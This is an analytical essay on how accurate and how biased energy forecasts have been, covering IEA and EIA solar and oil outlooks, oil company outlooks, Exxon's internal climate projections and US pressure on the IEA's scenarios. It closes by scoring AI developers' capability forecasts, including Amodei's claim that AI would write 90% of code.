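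The IEA's newest forecasts have new solar installations falling from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, then recovering slowly to 632 GW in 2030, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026), an article for a Norwegian energy and climate site. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) puts the total for 2026 to 2031 at 3.6 TW, or about 600 GW a year. Installations dip, return to their starting level and stay there, much as they did in Hoekstra's graph. This time BloombergNEF, whose forecasts have usually been more accurate, expects nearly the same, with 655 GW in 2025 and 658 GW in 2030.

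Growth in any technology eventually slows. Way and colleagues describe the usual path as a long period of exponential growth that tapers off as the market fills up. A forecaster who predicts the end of growth every year will therefore be right at some point, but that would be little evidence of skill. The evidence for a slowdown is stronger now than it was in 2016, because grid operators are switching panels off at sunny hours and yearly growth fell from 85% in 2023 to 12% in 2025. Some forecasts by solar power's supporters may now be too high. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, far above what either the IEA or BloombergNEF now forecasts for 2030.

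Published counts of new solar power also differ. For 2025, the IEA reported 605 GW in April 2026, as cited in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), and 634 GW in November. BloombergNEF counted 655 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The highest count is 10% above the lowest, a gap as large as BloombergNEF's average error since 2011. These differences can't explain a miss of 90%, but they can determine whether a forecast made within the past year was too high or too low.

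Evans found that the IEA's main long-range scenarios changed little between the 2025 and 2026 outlooks, including the Current Policies Scenario that the agency had revived a year earlier. The IEA calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history, but it put the possible consequences into a separate case, in which countries respond more strongly and oil and gas decline faster. Nobody can tell yet whether the agency kept its main scenarios steady out of good judgement or out of the old habit of staying close to last year's figure.

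The assumption that current law will continue once made official projections of American renewable energy too low, but it may now make some of them too high. In *Renewable electricity*, a chapter of its 2025 report, the IEA cut its forecast for American renewable growth by almost 50%, and for solar power alone by almost 40%, giving the early end of federal tax credits as one of the main reasons. Any EIA projection based on those credits lasting as long as the law then allowed includes subsidies that developers won't receive.

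## What the oil companies published and what they knew

Oil companies gain when people expect the world to keep buying oil. If this interest distorts their forecasts, their outlooks should be wrong in ways that a public agency's are not. *Forecasting Failure* (2017), published by Greenpeace UK and Oil Change International, is the best-known attempt to test this, and it covers the outlooks of ExxonMobil, BP and Shell. Its author, Greg Muttitt, was an adviser at Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels. Campaigners gain when investors distrust oil companies, so the report's figures need checking too.

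### Wind and solar in the companies' outlooks

The campaigners wrote that ExxonMobil's 2005 outlook forecast that wind and solar would supply 1% of world energy by 2030, and that the world reached that share in 2012. They described the forecast accurately. The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal reported that ExxonMobil expected wind and solar to grow about 11% a year and still supply only about 1% in 2030. Rex Tillerson, then the company's president, said the share would be less than 1% in a speech reported in Resilience's *ExxonMobil president sees long-term energy changes*.

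The 2012 date is less certain. The campaigners took ExxonMobil's later data for "other renewables", subtracted biofuels and drew a straight line between the years the company had published. But ExxonMobil had forecast that wind and solar would grow 11% a year and reach 1% in 2030, while total energy use grew 1.6% a year, which implies a share of about 0.1% in 2005. Reaching 1% by 2012 would have taken growth of nearly 40% a year, and wind power, by far the larger of the two, didn't grow that fast. The forecast and the later data probably count different things. The later data may include geothermal power, for example, and forecasters have several ways of converting wind power into units of primary energy. On a consistent count, the world probably passed 1% some years after 2012. Even if that took until 2017, ExxonMobil's forecast was 13 years too late.

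The company revised its figures, but they were again too low. In 2010 it expected wind and solar to reach 1.5% in about 2022, and by the campaigners' estimate they reached that level in 2016.

BP began publishing its outlook in 2011. In *BP's Energy Outlook*, the campaigner Muttitt (2017) compared the first seven editions with actual use of renewable energy. In each edition, BP forecast that yearly additions would soon stop growing, then repeated the pattern in the next edition from a higher starting point, much as the IEA did with solar. Muttitt used BP's own statistics to show how much this assumption matters. Renewables supplied the equivalent of 364 million tonnes of oil a year, and oil supplied about 4,500 million. Renewables would match that amount in about 18 years if they kept growing 15% a year, but would need more than 80 years if they grew by 50 million tonnes a year.

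Physics World's *How do oil companies see the energy future?* reports that BP's 2018 outlook forecast over 150% more solar power in 2035 than its 2015 outlook did. If the later figure is right, the earlier one was at least 60% too low. Muttitt gives BP some credit for publishing these revisions more openly than most forecasters do.

Some of the campaigners' other evidence is weaker. They counted 35 passages in the companies' outlooks about the drawbacks of renewable energy and four about challenges for oil and gas. Muttitt (2017), in *Don't Believe the Oil Companies' Phoney Forecasts*, counted five of the latter, since the total depends on what counts as a challenge. They also criticised BP for expecting only 6% of the world's cars to be electric by 2035, and contrasted this with a study's scenario in which strict regulation made almost every new car electric by 2025. *Oil demand outlook*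 (2026), by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy, shows the global share of electric vehicles only nearing 30%. The campaigners reasonably argued that BP should plan for fast change as well as slow, but they chose fast cases that suited their argument.

### Outlooks as arguments

The 2014 edition of ExxonMobil's *The Outlook for Energy* says its findings help guide the company's long-term investments. That gives ExxonMobil a reason to be accurate, because a bad forecast would cost it money. Campaigners point to Steve Coll's history of the company, *Private Empire*, which says its public affairs department started the publication in 2004 to reach "informed influentials" such as investors and policymakers. ExxonMobil could have both purposes, and an outsider can't tell from the outlook which one shaped a particular assumption.

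In August 2015, Shell cited future demand to defend its drilling off Alaska, where the cost worried investors. An executive said, "Hydrocarbons are going to be needed for an awfully long time", and that this was where Alaska fitted in. Shell abandoned the project the next month after a disappointing well, having spent at least $7 billion. Oil Change International's *Oil companies' flawed energy forecasts risk billions in investor capital* (2017) blames a distorted forecast, though it misdates the withdrawal to 2016.

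The mistake was to treat the forecast of demand as a reason to drill in Alaska. The forecast itself wasn't the problem, since the world uses more oil now than it did in 2015. But high demand doesn't mean buyers will need the most expensive oil, because cheaper producers may supply it first. Shell's own scenarios came with a warning that "investors should not rely on them when making an investment decision".

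An investor who distrusted Shell and relied on a public agency's forecast could have made a similar loss. Shell approved Carmon Creek, an oil sands project in Canada, in late 2013 and cancelled it half-built two years later, writing off $2 billion. The campaigners calculated that the project would have broken even with a 10% return in 2030 under the EIA's 2013 forecast of oil prices, and in 2060 under its 2015 forecast.

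Muttitt found BP's argument circular. BP's outlook predicted few electric cars partly because it left out regulation as a cause of sales and assumed little government support. BP's chief economist, Spencer Dale, then argued that governments would cut emissions more effectively by improving petrol and diesel engines than by supporting electric cars, and the forecast of low sales backed up his argument.

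Company forecasts also reach governments through official channels. In 2005 the US Energy Secretary asked the National Petroleum Council, a federal advisory committee, for advice, and it replied with *A comprehensive view to 2030 of global oil and natural gas* (2007). Lee Raymond, a former chief executive of ExxonMobil, chaired the study, which drew on public outlooks and private company ones. The council told the secretary that coal, oil and gas would "remain indispensable" and recommended more access to land for drilling. It also recommended tighter fuel economy standards and a predictable price on carbon emissions, which is hard to explain if the study was only a sales pitch. Because the council had merged the private outlooks, the secretary couldn't compare any one company's private forecast with its interests.

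Some energy companies can help make their own forecasts come true, as AI developers can. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) describes how a state-owned power company responded to scenarios that had assumed too close a link between economic growth and electricity use. The company promoted electric heating until demand rose as planned. An oil company can't do this on its own, but it can lobby against measures that would reduce demand.

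### Do companies err more than agencies?

The IEA and the EIA also underestimated solar power, so an oil company's low solar forecast doesn't show that interest caused the error. The campaigners themselves accept that many of their criticisms also fit the two agencies. Interest should appear as an extra error on top of the agencies':

extra error = company's signed error − agency's signed error

If a country installs 100 GW of solar panels after an agency projected 60 GW and an oil company projected 45 GW, the agency's error is −40% and the company's is −55%, so the company's extra error is −15 percentage points. If the company's interest explains the extra error, it should be negative for wind and solar and positive for oil and gas.

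No published study seems to run this test on energy outlooks. The table shows three rough attempts based on published figures. For oil, it uses the IEA's 2006 projections of 84 million barrels a day in 2005 and 106 million in 2020, listed in *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016). The outcome runs from 84 million to 105.1 million, which is OPEC's figure for 2025, reported in S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026).

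| Quantity | Oil company | Public agency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world oil use | ExxonMobil, 2005: 1.4% a year to 2030 | IEA, 2006: 1.6% a year to 2020 | 1.1% a year from 2005 to 2025 |
| North American gas | ExxonMobil, 2005: imports of liquefied gas reach 25% of supply by 2030 | EIA: production too low in nearly all its cases | The United States is the largest exporter of liquefied gas |
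| Renewable share of world electricity in 2040 | ExxonMobil, 2018: 30%; BP, 2018: 45% | IEA and IRENA, about 2018: 50–60% or more | Above 30% since 2023 |

ExxonMobil and the IEA both overestimated the growth of oil use. ExxonMobil's average growth forecast covers ten more years, in which it may have expected growth to slow, so the two were about equally wrong. The IEA's projection for 2020 was higher than the world's actual use in 2025. The pandemic explains part of both errors.

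ExxonMobil's gas forecast goes against the theory that forecasters favor their own interests. The company sells gas, yet it expected new American gas to become harder and more expensive to produce, and coal to regain ground in power stations as a result. Like the EIA, it missed the shale boom, even though its geologists presumably knew more about shale than the government's did.

ExxonMobil's forecast for renewable electricity is the best evidence of an extra error. The world passed the company's 2040 figure after only five years, while the higher forecasts could still prove right. The comparison is imperfect because the 50–60% range includes scenarios that start from a climate target. BP's forecast was also 15 points higher than ExxonMobil's, and since the two companies had much the same interest, something other than selling oil must explain that difference.

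These three cases prove little. The years and definitions don't match exactly, and someone could probably find other quantities that favour the opposite answer. Companies also use the agencies' work, which weakens the test. ExxonMobil's 2005 outlook drew on data from the IEA and the US Department of Energy, so an error in the official data could reappear in the company's forecast and make the two look equally biased.

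BP may also deserve more blame than an agency that makes equally large errors but only projects current policies. BP presented one path as the most likely, so its forecasts should be more accurate. If they are not, BP may have added a slant that cancelled out its advantage.

University modellers do not sell oil, so their projections offer another comparison. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared about 570 projections from 13 models in the IPCC's database with its own forecasts. For solar power, 85% of the projections were above its median cost forecast. Nobody knows yet which will prove right, but several scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has, which is almost certainly wrong. For wind power, the projections matched the paper's forecasts well.

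### How far apart the newest outlooks are

Oil producers' outlooks do not cluster above everyone else's, as they would if every producer slanted its forecasts the same way. The table gives world oil demand in millions of barrels a day.

| Outlook | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| BP, Current Trajectory scenario, September 2025 | 103.4 | 83 |
| Rystad Energy, September 2026 | 107.5 | 88 |
| OPEC, June 2026 | 113.3 | 124.1 |

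BP's and OPEC's forecasts of oil demand in 2050 differ by 41 million barrels a day, about 40% of what the world uses now. The IEA's figure of 113 million, in its Current Policies Scenario, is between them. ExxonMobil's newest outlook forecasts steady demand for crude oil, according to Industrial Info Resources' *ExxonMobil Global Outlook*. The company now expects higher global emissions in 2050 because coal use may fall more slowly (Dang, *Exxon Raises 2050 Global Emissions Forecast, Sees Slower Coal Decline*, 2026). Aker BP (2026), a Norwegian oil producer, expects demand of about 112 million barrels a day by 2035, compared with 97.8 million in BP's 2024 outlook. BP's figures come from BNN Bloomberg's *bp postpones oil demand peak prediction to 2030 from 2025* (2025), and OPEC's 2030 figure comes from The Business Times' *Opec sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak on horizon*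 (2026).

Shell is harder to judge because it publishes scenarios without saying which is likely. In its Sky scenario, which Physics World described in 2018, renewables supply 67% of the world's energy by 2070. A company that aimed only to promote oil probably would not publish that, but Sky also relies on capturing carbon dioxide from the remaining fossil fuels, a business in which Shell is a leader.

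BP's forecasts may have followed its strategy. Its forecast of oil demand in 2050 was 75 million barrels a day in 2023 and 76.8 million in 2024, according to Argus Media, and then rose to 83 million in September 2025. Earlier that year, BP had shifted its spending from renewable energy back to oil and gas. BP instead attributed the increase to slow gains in energy efficiency. Argus Media's *Weak energy efficiency could add 6mn b/d by 2035* (2025) reports that BP thinks continued slow gains alone could add 6 million barrels a day. The IEA also published a scenario with higher oil demand that autumn, so BP may simply have responded to the same news as other forecasters.

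High forecasts of oil demand can both help and hurt OPEC's members. They gain if governments believe that the world can't do without oil, but if other producers believe it too, those producers will drill more and take market share from OPEC. OPEC has raised its long-term forecast three years in a row, which it attributes to a worldwide shift towards policies that favour oil, according to Reuters' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026).

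The forecast for 2030 will be easier to check than the one for 2050. In October 2026 OPEC cut its forecast of oil demand growth for that year to 0.2 million barrels a day and expected growth of 2.6 million in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (2026). Demand would then have to grow by about 1.8 million barrels a day each year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the forecast 113.3 million, compared with about 1.1 million a year over the past twenty years.

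The IEA and OPEC disagree even about the current year. In August the IEA expected global oil demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. Both organisations forecast the same quantity for the same year, so the extra-error test can be applied once the final 2026 figures are out, although OPEC had two more months of data.

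### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Published outlooks can't show what a company privately expects. ExxonMobil's climate research gives a rare view of this because journalists obtained internal papers in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They found 16 projections of global temperature, dated 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. The company's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside work.

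Supran and colleagues assessed each projection from its year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's final year if that came sooner. They compared the projected warming per decade with the observed rate, and counted a projection as accurate if the difference could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both. They then compared projected and observed warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, so that errors in forecasting emissions wouldn't count against the climate model.

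By the first measure, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate, and by the second, 12 were (75%). Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same graph. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate by the first measure. Of the six projections that failed the first measure, two were too high and four too low, so the errors did not lean strongly in the direction that would have suited an oil company.

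They also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error from assuming no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.15°C, the model's error is 0.05°C, a quarter of the 0.20°C error from assuming no warming, so its skill is 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than assuming no warming scores below zero. ExxonMobil's 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the measure. Independent academic and government models from the same decades averaged 69%. ExxonMobil's average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent average was 0.19°C.

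In public, the company's leaders cast doubt on climate models. In 1999 Lee Raymond, its chief executive, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models weren't good enough. An internal Exxon projection from 1982, in a briefing marked for authorised company use only, implied that the higher level would bring 1.3°C more warming. The company's scientists had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected this warming.

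ExxonMobil denies that the study shows deception. According to Fortune (2023), its spokesman Todd Spitler said that the company's understanding of climate science had developed along with that of other scientists and that "those who talk about how 'Exxon Knew' are wrong in their conclusions". Scientific American reported that Spitler also said the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, which it had made public. ExxonMobil had called an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes "inaccurate and preposterous" and accused them of activism. Supran and Oreskes do have a side in the dispute, and disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in companies that deny climate change.

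The company's defence is partly right. Much of this knowledge was never secret, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a volume that the US Department of Energy published in 1985. But that makes the chief executives' statements harder to excuse, because they publicly contradicted what the company's own scientists had already told the government. The defence also doesn't change the skill scores, which anyone can check against the temperature record.

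So an interested company can employ forecasters who are as good as anyone else's and still mislead the public, because the people who speak for it choose what to pass on. The scientists may have had an advantage over the people who wrote the energy outlooks, because the climate's response to carbon dioxide didn't depend on the company's plans, while the outlooks required it to decide which future sales to expect. The campaign report contains no evidence that BP or ExxonMobil had more accurate solar forecasts that they didn't publish.

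The ExxonMobil case shows that a company can publish misleading forecasts even when its own researchers forecast well, and the same could be true of an AI developer. Outsiders had to wait 33 years to compare Exxon's 1982 projection with what its leaders had said. AI models become obsolete within months, so a similar delay would make the comparison too late to improve decisions about them.

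## How governments press on official forecasters

ExxonMobil's leaders could publicly contradict the company's scientists because they ran the company. Governments fund the IEA and the EIA, so they could try to control what those agencies publish. Neither agency sells energy, but the governments that fund them care how much oil people expect the world to burn, and those governments haven't always wanted the same forecast.

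### An agency founded by oil importers

According to Chatham House, the London think tank, Henry Kissinger created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, while he was US secretary of state, to weaken OPEC and scare consumer governments into importing less oil. If so, the agency had a reason to forecast high demand from the start, because importers who expect to need ever more foreign oil will try harder to save it. Oil companies like high forecasts because they reassure shareholders, who don't want to hear that the main product is in decline.

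In 2009 Paolo Scaroni, head of the Italian oil company Eni, complained that the IEA had overestimated oil demand every year since 2004. Such a pattern would fit the interests the IEA was founded to serve, but Chatham House offers a simpler explanation. Forecasters rarely foresee a break in a trend, and one who stays close to the others can always say everybody was wrong. Because many forecasters copy the IEA, its errors spread. Chatham House considers investors more dispassionate because their job is to protect wealth, but investors own shares and bonds whose prices depend on the same forecasts.

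Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) recounts that member governments later asked the IEA for help in meeting their goals under the Paris climate agreement, and that the agency broadened its work from oil and gas supply to clean energy. The IEA had once had reason to warn of ever-rising oil demand, but in 2021 it added the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario, which showed its members how to end most of that demand and in which the world needs no new oil and gas fields.

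### How the Current Policies Scenario left and came back

The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario from its World Energy Outlook in 2020, saying it was hard to imagine such a path prevailing. According to the Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), campaigners had complained that the scenario understated the growth of renewable energy. Every scenario in the 2020 to 2024 editions assumed that governments would carry out at least their firmest plans.

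American politicians then pressed the IEA to bring it back, including the House energy and commerce committee in 2024. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's modelling of a peak in fossil fuel use "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. The country pays 14% of the IEA's budget, according to The Irish Times and Evans, or around a quarter, according to Offshore Engineer. The two figures may count different kinds of payment, but losing either share would hurt the agency.

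The scenario returned in November 2025, with oil demand reaching 113 million barrels a day in 2050. The IEA denied that American pressure was the reason. It said the outlook had become more uncertain and that its member governments wanted several scenarios.

Three months later, at a meeting of energy ministers in Paris, Wright went further and told the agency to stop modelling net zero. Hernandez and Crellin (2026), in *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda*, described this as a one-year deadline, although Wright's own words were "in the next year or so". He weakened his threat to withdraw by saying that leaving was not his goal, because China might gain influence over the agency if the United States left.

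European ministers resisted. *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (Schonhardt, 2026) quotes Austria's energy secretary, Elisabeth Zehetner, as saying that Europe would not be "blackmailed". The dispute still affected what the IEA published. *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the meeting ended without its usual joint declaration, and that the summary issued instead mentioned climate change only twice.

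In September 2026 Wright repeated that the United States would reform the IEA or leave it, and said the agency should not produce "scenarios that are more politically popular". The next World Energy Outlook, published on November 19, kept the Current Policies, Stated Policies and Net Zero scenarios, as Evans reported on December 4. Wright's deadline falls in February 2027, so the IEA refused his main demand while the threat still stood.

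### The case that pressure worked

Climate campaigners say that the IEA gave in. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, said that Trump had pressured the agency to revive "a zombie scenario from the past" (Beer, 2025, *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*). The timing supports Hare, since the agency had called the scenario implausible in 2020 and restored it within months of Wright's threat. Evans found that the scenario came ahead of the others in both the main text and the data tables, and that the text mentioned it almost as often as Stated Policies.

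The IEA's stated reason, greater uncertainty, is also incomplete. It would have justified more scenarios in 2022 too, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the agency didn't restore this one then. The agency's defenders can reply that governments were strengthening their energy policies in 2022, whereas by 2025 some were weakening them, which made a future without new policies easier to believe.

Critics also object to the scenario's assumptions. Evans writes that it would require, among other things, Japan and South Korea to abandon their latest electricity plans, EU countries to miss their coal phase-out dates, and India, Brazil and Turkey not to launch their emissions trading schemes as planned. The Australian investor group ACCR argues in its *Investor bulletin IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* that the scenario is no guide for investment, because enacted policies have kept changing in ways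 that reduce fossil fuel use.

The name "Current Policies" also doesn't reflect the scenario's slower uptake of new technologies, which is partly due to weak infrastructure and a shortage of finance, according to IEA documentation. A reader who knows only the name would think laws explain the whole difference from Stated Policies.

### The case that the scenario corrected an error

The strongest defence of the change comes from two former official forecasters, Neil Atkinson, who ran the IEA's oil division, and Adam Sieminski, who ran the EIA. They wrote their critique with Mark Mills for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a research group that favours what it calls energy realism. They argue that for five years the IEA left out the path the world was actually on. Fossil fuels supplied 87% of the world's primary energy in 2010 and still supplied 80.6% in 2024, while governments were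 trimming subsidies for electric cars and postponing bans on petrol ones.

They also say that governments need a baseline. A minister who wants to know how much oil a new fuel standard would save has to compare a future with the standard to one without it. If every scenario includes planned policies, nobody can see what those policies contribute or what would be lost by dropping them. This argument doesn't depend on the Current Policies Scenario being likely or on anything Wright said about the IEA.

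Their claim that the older scenarios assumed success is less convincing. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario doesn't assume that governments will meet their official targets, and the agency judges which plans are likely to go ahead. Their own evidence is also mixed. The fossil share fell by 0.9 points in 2024, from 81.5% the year before, about twice the average yearly fall since 2010. One year is weak evidence, but that fall doesn't suggest that the transition has stalled.

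Changes in the Stated Policies Scenario offer a partial test of the two accounts. If the old version was too hopeful, or if Washington was influencing the modellers, the new version should have more fossil fuel, and it does. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that its projected oil demand for 2035 was 1.3 million barrels a day higher in the 2025 edition than in the 2024 one, and that gas and coal demand were 9% and 10% higher. But American policy had also changed. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* attributes a 30% cut in projected American renewable capacity for 2035 to policy changes. Honest modellers would therefore have revised the figures in the same direction without any pressure from Washington.

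The revisions have also gone in both directions. Evans describes how the scenario's peak in fossil fuel use moved earlier in successive editions between 2020 and 2024, and how its gas peak moved later in 2025. This record doesn't fit a forecaster who is always too hopeful, although the 2024 edition may have been too hopeful.

Neither account fully explains the IEA's actions. The agency kept the net zero scenario, the one Washington disliked most, which a captured agency would probably have dropped. But it also waited until 2025 to give governments a baseline, and an agency that followed only the data would have had no obvious reason to wait. Pressure probably brought the baseline back sooner and more prominently than the modellers would have chosen, but nobody has shown that it changed any of the numbers.

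### How the choice of headline steers readers

The IEA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so the order of the chapters and the choice of headlines influence which scenario readers think matters most.

Journalists drew different headlines from the same outlook on the same day. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) began with oil and gas demand rising through 2050 under current policies. Evans put the peak first in "Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030 – unless 'stated policies' are abandoned". Both headlines were accurate about a scenario, but they differed on whether the normal course of events is a world without new laws or one where governments keep to their plans.

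AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, pointed out that some journalists had mistakenly compared the 2025 Current Policies Scenario with the previous year's Stated Policies Scenario and announced a reversal. Comparing Stated Policies in both years shows a much smaller change.

The two scenarios in the 2025 outlook differed as follows. The investment figures are from Atkinson and colleagues, the warming figures from Evans, and the rest from the IEA.

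| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| New solar plants each year to 2035 | Stuck at about 540 GW | Rapid expansion of renewables continues |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 |
| World energy demand by 2035 | 15% higher | About 8% higher |
| Oil and gas investment missing over ten years at current spending | $750 billion | $300 billion |
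| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

Suppose an official advising a government on how much new drilling to encourage gives the Current Policies Scenario a 20% chance and Stated Policies an 80% chance. The expected shortfall in investment is 0.2 × $750 billion + 0.8 × $300 billion, or $390 billion. A colleague who sees only an accurate headline about Current Policies would plan for $750 billion, nearly twice as much. If the chances were reversed, the expected shortfall would be $660 billion, and a colleague who saw only an accurate headline about Stated Policies would plan for $300 billion, less than half of that.

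Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of political pressure on a forecaster that doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. If the IEA had given its Current Policies Scenario a 10% probability in 2024 and 40% in 2025, critics could have demanded reasons and later scored both figures against what happened. Adding a scenario, removing one or moving one to the front gives them nothing to score. This was the case both when the IEA dropped the scenario in 2020, which suited campaigners, and when it brought it back in 2025, which suited Washington.

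Some readers also sort forecasters by scenario. In *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, written for the research institute Resources for the Future, Raimi, Joiner and colleagues (2026) compared the main outlooks. They grouped the IEA's Current Policies Scenario with the outlooks of ExxonMobil and OPEC, and its Stated Policies Scenario with those of BP and BloombergNEF. A politician can therefore cite the IEA in support of either group.

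The revived scenario's weakest assumption, that solar installations will stay flat at 540 GW a year, now looks more plausible. Installations in 2025 were well above that level, though that count may include more panels than the scenario's does. The IEA now expects them to fall back to about 540 GW in 2026. A scenario revived under pressure can still be roughly right, so evidence of pressure doesn't show that its numbers are wrong.

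### What the EIA's independence protects

Many governments fund the IEA, and they want different things from it. When the United States demanded changes to its scenarios, European governments resisted, which helped the agency keep all of them. The EIA answers to a single government and relies instead on a law to protect it from political pressure.

The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 placed the EIA inside the department that Wright now runs. It also lets the EIA publish its forecasts without another official's approval, so although Wright can threaten to pull the United States out of the IEA over its scenarios, he can't require the EIA to submit its forecasts for approval.

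The EIA has published unwelcome findings under the current administration. In January 2026 President Trump told an audience in Davos that wind turbines were for losers, according to Schonhardt. Two months later the EIA reported in its retrospective that wind and solar power had grown faster than it had projected. This was a mild test of the agency's independence, because it was admitting old errors rather than predicting a future the president disliked.

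The law doesn't protect the administrator's job. The president nominates the administrator and the Senate confirms the choice. The act requires a professional background suited to managing energy information but sets no fixed term. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs, hours after it published weak figures. The EIA's staff could reasonably conclude that being allowed to publish without approval doesn't protect anyone from punishment afterwards.

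The law doesn't protect the EIA's budget or staff either. Congress sets the budget. In the spring of 2025 more than 100 of the agency's roughly 350 employees left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and the agency cancelled that year's International Energy Outlook, its long-range projections for the whole world. The outlook was his own department's alternative to the IEA's global scenarios, which Wright was attacking that year. Cuts can have this effect even if nobody aims them at the forecasts.

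A government can also change the EIA's projections lawfully, without speaking to the modellers, by changing the law, because the agency's central case assumes that current law continues. In support of the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, Atkinson and colleagues point out that the EIA has also long projected strong growth in oil demand. That agreement is weak evidence that demand will grow, because both agencies reached their results by assuming few or no new policies.

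## What AI developers predicted and what happened

AI developers mostly make forecasts in interviews, livestreams and essays, and nobody has to keep a list of them, whereas energy agencies publish theirs in tables and keep the old editions. Anyone who wants to score the developers' forecasts must find the exact words, work out when each forecast was due and decide what result would have proved it wrong.

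That last step rules out many of them. An executive who says that something "could" happen by 2026 can be proved right but not wrong. The table lists thirteen capability forecasts by developers and shows which were worded firmly enough to be proved wrong. Warnings of harm need separate treatment.

| Forecaster and date | Wording | Due | Could it fail? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
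| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Yes | Missed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Yes | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | No | Over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |
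| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | "We expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Yes | Not yet due |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 | No end date | No | Open |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has an intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | No | OpenAI says it has one |
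| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that it has "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | No | Not yet due |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | Four forecasts, from a Nobel-level discovery to AI that designs its successors | May 2027 to end of 2028 | Yes | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person days "could come into range this year" | End of 2026 | No | Happened |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI "could be capable" of tasks that take a person weeks | End of 2027 | No | Not yet due |

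Six of the thirteen predictions can't be scored because they rely on "may", "could" or "plausible". The other seven can be scored, but five aren't due yet. Musk and Amodei made the remaining two, and both expected AI to advance faster than it did.

Musk made his forecast in a post on X, his social network. There is no agreed test for "smarter than any single human", but the AI of December 2025 would have failed any reasonable one. METR is an independent testing organisation, and the strongest model it had measured by then completed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours.

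### The 90% forecast

Amodei, whose forecast is the most famous of the thirteen, didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, checked the forecast seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and relied partly on private conversations with the company's staff. It found that AI wrote about 90% of the lines that engineers merged into shared code on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the whole company. The signed error is therefore (90 − 50) / 50, or about +80%.

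A forecast can miss by a lot and still beat the assumption that nothing will change. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI speeds up the company's own research, AI's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Someone who assumed no change would have predicted perhaps 3% and missed by 47 points, while Amodei missed by 40. His forecast scores about 15% on the kind of skill score that Supran and colleagues used for ExxonMobil's climate projections.

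The forecast was wrong mainly about the date. By May 2026, fourteen months after the interview, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. An error of eight months or so would have been tolerable for an official drafting a rule that takes two years to come into force, but not for a company that planned its summer 2025 hiring around the forecast.

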